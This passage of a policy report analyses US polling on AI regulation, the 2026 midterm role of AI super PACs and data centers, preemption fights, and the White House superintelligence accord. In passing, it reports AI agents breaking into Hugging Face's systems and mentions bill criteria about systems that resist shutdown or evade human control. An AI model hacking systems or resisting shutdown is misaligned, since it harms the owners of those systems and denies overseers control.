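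The equivalent figure in the Napolitan poll is only 57%. Fox News's question gave China as a reason to move fast, whereas Napolitan's presented Chinese leadership in AI as a possible result of strict rules. Napolitan's wording makes the downside of caution much clearer. Napolitan also asked about "strict government regulations", which may appeal to fewer people than a careful approach. Either difference could explain the lower figure.

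More people seem to choose caution than competition, even when the question says that caution could mean falling behind China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead as a result. A year earlier, a majority in another Change Research survey had supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development. TIME reported on a poll that tested the industry's argument more directly. A large majority of voters doubted that the United States should race ahead without domestic regulation to compete with China.

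Republicans are more divided than Democrats on this trade-off, but they don't reject regulation. In the Change Research survey, more Republicans favored stricter rules than opposed them, even at the risk of the US losing its lead in AI. Only 13% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market instead of regulating it, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). In the Napolitan poll, 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats saw limited regulation as the bigger risk, but with perhaps 350 respondents from each party, that gap is within sampling error.

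### A randomized test

Comparisons between separate polls are weak evidence of how wording affects answers, because the polls also differ in date, sample and subject. An experiment avoids this by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same survey. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes one such experiment on the China argument, which GovAI ran as part of its 2018 survey.

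Every respondent first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The others each read one of three short news articles:

- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quote from a National Security Council official.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quote from Elon Musk.
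- An arms race could increase that risk, with a quote from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

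On average, people weakly agreed with both policies. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one policy always went with opposition to the other, so whether someone wanted to compete was almost unrelated to whether they wanted to cooperate. This is stronger evidence than the invented example above that many Americans don't see the two goals as alternatives, because GovAI stated a downside of each policy and people still didn't treat them as opposites.

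The article about staying ahead of China had little effect. Only the Musk article clearly changed opinions. GovAI estimated that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, and people who read it were more likely to see the two policies as mutually exclusive.

The experiment is a limited guide to opinion in 2026 because it concerned military AI and GovAI ran it years before most people had used a chatbot. It also couldn't measure the effect of mentioning China, because all the groups had already read about China. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask two random halves of a sample the Reuters/Ipsos question, replacing "the rest of the world" with "China" for one half.

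### Pollsters with an interest in the answer

In the AI Policy Institute's best-known result from June, 86% of likely voters agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, and 6% disagreed. The statement mentioned no drawbacks, such as cost or delay, and agree/disagree questions tend to attract agreement. Another 'agree' result, 84%, was for a statement that there was a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure that this risk "is addressed". Those who agreed may have believed in the risk, or may have just seen no harm in Congress looking into it.

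The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) claims that the survey's central questions presented regulation together with the counterargument. The published wording of the question with the most lopsided result, in which 78% chose mandatory safeguards and 8% chose no regulation, doesn't support this claim. It listed bioweapons and AI evading human control among the dangers that safeguards would address, but didn't mention slower progress or foreign rivals. Support was lower where the institute included such objections. Government safety testing got 59% after a warning that it could slow American AI development, and shared international standards got 55% after opponents' argument that adversaries like China would continue without restrictions. The objections may not explain the lower support, since these were different policies, but a majority still supported each one.

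The survey also shows how much answers to a forced choice depend on the alternative. The institute asked about a ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's until research showed they would be safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safeguards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The institute interprets the 63% mainly as a rejection of unregulated AI, which seems right. The same caution applies to the 73% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, since few people would turn down safe and responsible development unless the alternative were very attractive.

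TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) has the opposite bias. It asked voters about the danger of falling behind, and 69% said they would be concerned if adversaries like China were winning the AI race. That result doesn't show how many would accept weaker safeguards to prevent this. In the same poll, 75% wanted a single national AI policy, while only 16% in the AI Policy Institute's poll would bar states from regulating AI. The two results are compatible because half of the institute's respondents would let states regulate until Congress passes a federal law.

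In a less publicized question, the institute asked voters which goal mattered more in AI policy. Keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage was the choice of 71%, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. In the same survey, 69% preferred safety review to faster development, so at least 40% of voters favored both safety review and strategic advantage. These voters may see restricting AI companies as part of competing with China, which would help explain why people can favor both caution and competition. Export controls, which 64% supported, are one such restriction.

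### The price of a slowdown

Most Americans at least mildly want the United States to lead in AI, but most choose caution when they have to pick between the two. The preference for caution appears in samples from a voter file and from opt-in panels, and in polls by both news organizations and advocates of regulation. This preference holds less reliably when caution might mean China takes the lead.

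It is harder to say what people mean by slowing down. Extra weeks of testing before a release and a ban on more powerful models would both slow development, but 55% support for a slowdown in general doesn't mean 55% support for either. The CBS News results are also hard to interpret because a country can slow down and still move faster than its rival if the rival slows down too. The AI Policy Institute found 55% support for shared standards, which suggests some support for joint restraint, but it asked about working with "other countries" without specifying whether they included China.

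The polls also did not specify how much Americans would give up by slowing down. Change Research came closest by raising the possibility of losing the lead to China, but some respondents may have thought this unlikely, and others may have thought China was already ahead. Respondents did not have to say how much economic growth they would give up, or how long they would wait for the medical breakthroughs that most people in the CBS News poll expected from AI. A pollster could test their willingness to wait by telling randomly assigned groups that a slowdown would delay new treatments by six months, two years or five years, then comparing support across the groups.

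## The 2026 midterm elections

On 3 November 2026, halfway through President Trump's term, Americans elected a new House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. It was the first national test of whether opinions about AI affect how people vote, as Curi wrote in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (2026). The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* gives Democrats 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, with some ballots still uncounted, and calls the result their biggest congressional landslide in half a century. After such a large win, almost any position Democrats campaigned on looks like a winning one, so the effect of AI is hard to isolate.

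### Two funding networks

Two rival networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, tried to influence AI policy through the election. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, favors light regulation and a single set of federal rules that overrides state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) traces the strategy to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that spent heavily against candidates who favored rules it disliked and supported sympathetic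 candidates in both parties.

Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future, and supports stricter rules. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads it with Chris Stewart, a Republican. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

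NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First, by its own count, over $63 million, for a total of at least $117 million. Stan cites a much lower $79 million for all AI super PACs, from a tracker that covers 68 House and Senate seats. The tracker leaves out state contests such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million, and the networks' totals may also include general advertising about AI. These differences may not explain the whole gap. Even the higher total is about a quarter of the more than $445 million that Elon Musk alone spent on the election.

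### Safe seats and win rates

Leading the Future's candidates won more often than Public First's. NDTV Profit counted wins for 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed (85%), with two races still uncalled, and for 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). But Leading the Future spread its money widely and backed many candidates in safe seats, where one party nearly always wins, and most of them would have won without its help.

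Suppose candidates in safe seats win 95% of the time and candidates in close contests win half the time. A network that backs 40 candidates in safe seats and 8 in close contests should expect 42 winners out of 48, while one that backs 4 in safe seats and 13 in close contests should expect about 10 out of 17. The numbers of safe seats are invented, but they nearly reproduce both networks' records without assuming any effect from money or AI policy.

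Both networks mostly stayed out of the contests that decided control of Congress. A few days before the election, Sledge compared federal spending records with independent race ratings and found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of the money had gone to party primaries.

A winning candidate doesn't necessarily share the views of the network that paid for the ads. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, ended up favoring state AI regulations that the network's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Curi found that the two networks' television and digital ads largely avoided AI, so many voters would not have known it was at stake.

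### Alex Bores in New York

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, about 42% of what the networks spent on primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

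Bores's defeat was probably Leading the Future's most prominent success, but it is weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. The networks' total spending can't explain the defeat either, since almost twice as much of it was on Bores's side. The attacks may still have lost him votes, and they may have made other legislators fear that writing an AI law could bring an expensive campaign against them. No published evidence settles whether the attacks had either effect.

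The fight also hurt Leading the Future. Brockman had given it $25 million in 2026 and planned to give the same amount again, but withdrew the second donation after many OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the only Democrat among the super PAC's named funders, distanced himself from it in mid-October and said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again.

### Darline Graham in South Carolina

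The industry's largest spending on a competitive general-election race supported Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, put $4.8 million into the race in its final weeks. Stan gives the same sum. NDTV Profit gives a figure of more than $4.1 million, perhaps because its count missed some late spending, and attributes the money to Leading the Future itself.

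Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Carson said the defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". That goes too far, because the $4.8 million spent to help Graham arrived only once a normally safe seat looked vulnerable, and candidates who need late help often lose, whoever pays for it. Andrews also campaigned on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools, so even voters who chose her for her technology policies may not have been thinking about data centers. The race does show that the money was not enough for Graham to win in a very bad year for Republicans.

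### The exit poll

In NBC News's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (23% said "crucial" and 33% said "major", according to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). These two groups together backed Democrats by 65% to 33%. Two-thirds of all voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

The polling firm SSRS ran the exit poll for a group of media organizations (Asianet Newsable, *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes*, 2026). CBS News's similar figures probably come from the same interviews, so they are not independent confirmation. SSRS combines interviews at polling places with thousands conducted before election day. It later adjusts the results to match the actual vote, and the earliest figures are best treated as estimates (Edwards-Levy, *CNN exit polls find voters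 in key races dissatisfied with Trump*, 2025).

AI came last among five issues in a set of exit-poll results, from 79,668 voters, that Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) reproduces:

| Issue | Crucial or major factor | Minor or no factor |
|---|---|---|
| Government corruption | 90% | 10% |
| Cost of living | 89% | 11% |
| Iran war | 74% | 26% |
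| Immigration enforcement | 73% | 27% |
| AI and data centers | 56% | 44% |

Voters could call every issue crucial, so the groups overlap heavily. At least four-fifths of the voters who gave weight to AI, or at least 45% of all voters, must also have given weight to the cost of living. More than half of the voters who gave weight to AI must also have given weight to the Iran war. The 65–33 split is therefore among people who had several reasons to vote against the party in power.

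The question also combined two subjects. A voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of losing control of AI could both have answered "major factor", so the results don't show how many voters had each concern. News organizations also described the question differently. Nazzaro and Frazin present the 56% as a finding about data centers alone, while CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) refers to "AI data centers".

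### AI as a priority

Questions that limit the number of choices are a better measure of how much an issue matters to voters. Navigator Research, a polling project that advises progressive groups, regularly asks registered voters to pick the five issues most important for the president and Congress to focus on. According to its *2025 Wrapped* (2025), 7% picked AI in December 2025, while 57% picked inflation and the cost of living. AI was level with vaccines and censorship, and just behind abortion. Second-hand reports put AI at 21% about a year later.

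If that later figure is right, the share of voters who put AI among their top five priorities tripled in a year, though nearly four in five still left it out. The increase would be far too large to be chance, since the margin of error on the change would be about 3 points with samples of 1,000. Navigator uses an opt-in panel, but the usual biases of such a panel should affect both polls similarly.

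Other evidence points to a fast rise from a low base. Blue Rose Research (2026), which polls through online panels, placed AI 29th out of 39 issues in January but found that its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. In the April survey reported in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of senior congressional staffers named AI or data centers among the three issues that would be most important to voters in November, compared with 93% for inflation.

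The staffers were roughly right about the ranking. In the exit poll, voters most often named the economy as their single most important issue, followed by the state of democracy (CBS News, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that a pre-election Marquette poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centers, but voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

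### Whether AI decided the result

Carson called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and told Politico that AI safety would be a litmus test for politicians in 2028. The first claim depends on how many votes the issue of AI changed. Leading the Future also claimed successes. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate, and that anyone serious about it should build a broad coalition. Hunt has a point, because there are only 54 Democratic senators and Trump could veto a bill that passed.

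Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute went further than either network, telling Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. The exit poll makes this very hard to believe. About 6 in 10 voters said Trump was a factor in their House vote, and his approval rating was 38%. According to CBS News, most voters said his tariffs had hurt the economy and that military action against Iran was the wrong decision. The war had also helped push fuel prices to a record for an election day. Hot Air's *What the Exit Polls Say About Why Republicans Lost* (2026) quotes a figure of 62% voting Democratic among voters who gave weight to the war, which is close to the figure for AI. Reasoning that credits AI with the Democrats' victory would also credit the war, which mattered to more voters.

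Party loyalty alone could explain much of the 65–33 split. In Pew Research Center's June survey, Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to be concerned about AI. A Democrat who disliked AI and voted for the party as usual would have added to the split, even though AI didn't affect their vote.

The best evidence that opposition to data centers influenced votes comes from an August survey of 1,000 adults. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports that 48% of respondents who opposed data centers planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with support for Democrats after controlling for party, ideology and demographic traits, but the controls didn't include views of the war or fuel prices. Support for Democrats may also have led some people to oppose data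 centers, since Democratic candidates campaigned against them.

Several other results suggest that AI changed few votes. Most Republicans in the exit poll opposed a new data center in their area, and most of them voted Republican anyway. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. If AI policy had driven votes, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better, though there were few such races. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott turned against data centers during the campaign and said the state would stop issuing new permits, but he lost to Gina Hinojosa, who wanted a moratorium on building them. Voters may have doubted his sincerity or voted on other issues.

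Later studies have not settled the question. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a Hart Research poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters. Climate Power, an advocacy group that sees data centers as a winning issue, publicized the result. The lead also doesn't show that the issue changed anyone's vote.

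More in Common, an organization that studies political division, found in a post-election survey that voters ranked the cost of living first. The National Memo's *Beyond Midterm's 'Blue Wave'* (2026), which describes the survey, also estimates that 6% of Republican voters chose a Democrat, about the same as the 5% in 2024, and that more 2024 Trump voters than 2024 Democratic voters stayed home. These estimates are rough because people often misremember their past votes. If they are right, few Republicans can have switched to a Democrat because of AI, though it could still have kept some at home or swayed independents.

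AI may have mattered more where a data center was a local issue. In New Jersey's 2nd district, the Republican congressman Jeff Van Drew won by 17 points in 2024 and lost by three in 2026, a swing of 20 points. A large data center was under construction there, and one of its developers had called his support critical. Hundreds of residents had objected at public meetings, The New Republic reports. But the data center may not explain his loss, because preliminary exit-poll figures in Townhall show that suburban voters nationwide also swung 20 points toward Democrats. A better test would compare many districts where a data center was planned with otherwise similar districts where none was.

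### Opposition to data centers and concern about AI safety

The clearest defeats for the AI industry were in local votes on data centers, the warehouse-like buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Counts differ because trackers include different measures and some published before all the results were in. NDTV Profit says 43 cities voted for restrictions. Stan reports that voters backed restrictions in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, cites a count of 44 of 47 from the advocacy group More Perfect Union. The measures ranged from bans to energy limits and advisory votes, according to The Free Press Journal, and more than half of the 41 were in Ohio.

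In More Perfect Union's count, 77% of voters supported restrictions. But only 265,967 people voted on these measures, fewer than 6,000 per measure on average, and such votes are likely to happen where people already object to a project. The national polls are better evidence of how widespread the opposition is. In the exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

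Most of the reasons people give have little to do with AI safety. The August survey asked respondents to explain their views in their own words:

| Reason given | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Broad distrust of AI and its industry | 13% |
| Higher utility costs | 10% |

Only the 13% come close to expressing concern about AI safety, and some of them may have distrusted the companies without fearing their technology. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), an October telephone poll of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, opponents of data centers cited environmental damage, effects on life near the sites, and water and electricity use. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) also lists disappointment over jobs, and finds that these complaints cross party lines. A factory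 that used as much water and power might well have met similar resistance.

Voters' attitudes toward AI and toward local data centers tend to go together. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a local data center, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. For people who dislike AI for any reason, a data center is one of the few parts of the industry they can see and vote against. Blocking one may protect a town's water supply, but the company can build elsewhere, and the vote doesn't limit what its models may do.

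Some Georgia Republicans support AI regulation but don't oppose data centers. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution poll, 61% of the state's Republicans wanted the federal government to do more to regulate AI, while 47% opposed more data centers. At least 14% therefore wanted more regulation without opposing construction. A candidate who campaigned only against data centers would not have addressed these voters' concerns about AI.

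## Washington: from the 99–1 Senate vote to the White House accord

In 2025 and 2026, states passed most of the new American rules on AI, while federal officials argued over preemption, which means overriding state laws with a federal law or order. That debate is a good guide to what officials want. Nearly everyone in Congress says that AI should be safe and that America should lead, but when they vote on preemption they have to decide who may regulate AI and how strictly.

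### The moratorium

In June 2025 Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The committee's first version tied the ban to $500 million in new federal broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The bill was moving through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans could have passed the ban without Democratic votes.

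Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported the moratorium and that it was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta. They wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more proposals pending.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the ban would override state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, according to the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws or feared losing broadband grants. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that exempted certain state laws,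 according to Inside Privacy. She then backed out of the deal, saying that technology companies could still "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She told MeriTalk that Congress should pass federal laws on children's online safety and privacy before blocking the states.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, so not all 99 senators opposed preemption. Once the compromise collapsed, supporters had little to gain from backing a measure that was about to fail. Before then the shorter version had some momentum, as Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, and it might have come close to passing.

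The vote is also weak evidence of concern about losing control of AI. The senators who led the opposition talked about fraud, children and artists. They were unwilling to cancel state protections when Congress had nothing to replace them with, a position a senator could hold without thinking about frontier AI.

### Preemption by executive order

Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A president can't repeal state laws by order and generally needs a statute to override them, so the order relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions.

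| Date | Step | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | Senate removes the moratorium | States stay free to regulate |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump's executive order | Federal lawsuits and loss of some broadband money |
| 20 March 2026 | White House legislative framework | None unless Congress passes a national standard |
| 1 July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) seeks comment on a policy statement | None yet; the FTC would treat state laws that conflict with federal regulation as preempted |
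| 23 July 2026 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | Would bar new state duties for AI developers in three areas |
| 19 November 2026 | One sponsor proposes a rewrite | Would let stricter state laws stand |

Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws. EPIC said the FTC had no such authority either.

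Federal pressure may weaken state AI laws even without a court victory. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement based largely on notices. EPIC said the new law removed many safety and testing requirements. The timing suggests the lawsuits contributed, though Colorado's legislators may have had other reasons to rewrite the law.

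Trump's main argument is that regulation could end the United States' lead over China, as The Daily Beast's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders* reports. The argument is a serious one because American safety rules bind American developers. If those developers wait months for approvals and Chinese developers don't, the most capable models may be Chinese. The United States would then lose military and economic advantages and have less say over how companies build advanced AI, which would still be dangerous. State laws could add to the delay, because a company that sells one model nationwide may have to build it to the strictest state's standard.

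The strength of the China argument depends on how much a given rule slows developers down. Publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident takes staff time but need not delay a model by months, as a ban on training more powerful models would. The argument is therefore much stronger against a pause than against reporting and auditing requirements, which are most of what states have passed.

Trump's policy on chips also fits poorly with it. In December 2025 his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If computing power largely decides who leads in AI, shipping those chips could do more to narrow the American lead than an audit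 requirement in California. A defender of the sales could reply that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But by November, members of both parties were trying to add tighter chip controls to the annual defense bill.

### State laws on frontier AI

States kept legislating in the meantime. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

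California added two laws on outside scrutiny of AI in 2026. SB 813 gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 2029 and is meant to keep unregistered firms from selling audits. Neither law requires developers to be able to shut their models down with a "kill switch", according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill with that requirement two years earlier. He was evidently more comfortable with outside checks on AI companies than with rules on how they control their models.

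Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, also proposed such a bill. It would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew the bill in 2026 and plans to bring it back, as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

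### One federal standard

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, makes the most detailed case for a single national standard. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, points to state laws that require websites to verify users' ages but also restrict the personal information they would need to do it. States may also define AI products differently. A large company can pay lawyers to work out the differences, but a small one may stop serving the state. People who doubt that AI is safe and want strict rules could also want those rules to be the same in all 50 states.

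CCIA's numbers are less convincing. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131 (about 12%), so the bill count greatly exaggerates how many rules companies have to follow.

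In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to trade preemption for federal safety rules. They published a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden some state laws for three years, and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, who would have to report incidents, assess risks and accept independent audits. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In return, states could not impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but would keep their laws on children and on how businesses use AI.

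This is a fairly strict standard, since no federal official currently has general power to halt a frontier model in this way. A safety group nevertheless complained that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia objected to the timing, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

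After the election, Trahan proposed changing the bill's preemption from a ceiling to a floor. In a hypothetical case, federal law might require developers to report a dangerous incident within three days, while one state required a report within one day and another allowed ten. A ceiling would make the deadline three days everywhere, while a floor would let the first state keep its one-day deadline but hold the second to three days.

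A floor gives safety advocates most of what they want from preemption but gives industry much less, because companies would still face different rules in different states. Someone would also have to decide which law is stricter when one state requires faster reports and another more detailed ones. According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of November, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

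### Support for binding rules in both parties

Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican from Missouri, and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, both want binding rules. Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in and called the company's test "reckless". He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed letting victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, campaigned against the moratorium in 2025 and that October signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

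Supporters of binding rules argue that competition gives each company a reason to skip an expensive precaution if its rivals might skip it too, even when all of them would prefer that everyone took it. A law can remove that pressure in a way that an unenforced promise can't. In WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, Nat Purser, whose organization supports mandatory audits, argues that models become harder to oversee as they become more powerful. If she is right, waiting for clearer evidence of danger is risky, because the evidence may arrive when it is harder to act on.

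The members who accept this argument disagree about how far to go. Hawley and Murphy would make companies pay for damage after it occurs. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would require a kill switch and let the homeland security secretary order its use after certain catastrophes. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed.

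The Sanders–Casar bill shows how hard it is to write a ban. Its criteria for superintelligence include whether a system can speed up AI research, break into secured systems, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. AI agents had already broken into Hugging Face's systems, and AI companies already use their models for research. If a system had to meet only one or two of the criteria, the ban would cover systems that most researchers wouldn't call superintelligent. If it had to meet all of them, a developer might argue that its model fell just short.

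Even supporters of preemption no longer treat catastrophic risk as a Democratic issue. In September 2026 Cruz and John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, negotiated a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. LaCasse reports that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned of human extinction, largely motivated the talks, according to people familiar with them. After the election, Cruz said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk.

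### The White House accord

While those talks went on, Trump chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 he and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, and it has four parts, which Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists:

- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keeps them from hacking other systems.
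- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An external auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and oversees the controls.

Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the meeting but did not sign.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". All three could support the accord because it says its measures might later become law but not when or how, which let Sacks treat it as an alternative to regulation while Amodei could treat it as an early version of regulation.

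The accord and the FRONTIER Act both provide for outside audits, but a company can break the accord without a legal penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also has no common government-appointed auditor and no standard testing method. A company could choose a lenient auditor, and two companies could pass audits that measured different things.

The administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December, and the White House said they had agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They will "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027, when minimum standards for internal controls are also due, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The added dates make the accord easier to check, provided the companies publish who audited them and what the auditors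 found. There is some reason for doubt, since more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked the administration to publish an earlier White House framework for reviewing models before release, and one group went to court to obtain it.

### Surveys and codings of officials

Bills and speeches about AI come mostly from the members of Congress who care most about it. Surveys of officials could show what the rest think, but few such surveys exist.

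GovAI surveyed local officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's launch. Most supported federal oversight of AI. Democrats were more supportive than Republicans, but Republican support grew to a majority between the two surveys. These officials have no vote in Congress, and the survey is now three years old, so it is mainly useful as a sign that Republican officials were open to regulation before the fight over preemption began.

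Congressional aides are closer to federal decisions. In a Capitol Pulse survey, 57% favored a mix of federal and state AI rules and 37% wanted federal rules only. Support for the mix was almost identical among Republican aides (57.5%) and Democratic aides (57%), according to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*. HillFaith, a Christian site for congressional staff, gives neither the dates nor the sample size. Even a random sample would need about 190 aides for the margin of error on the 57% to exclude an even split. Figures for small groups are less reliable. HillFaith highlights that 77% of Republican women favored the mix, but if 20 of them answered, the margin of error would be about 18 points.

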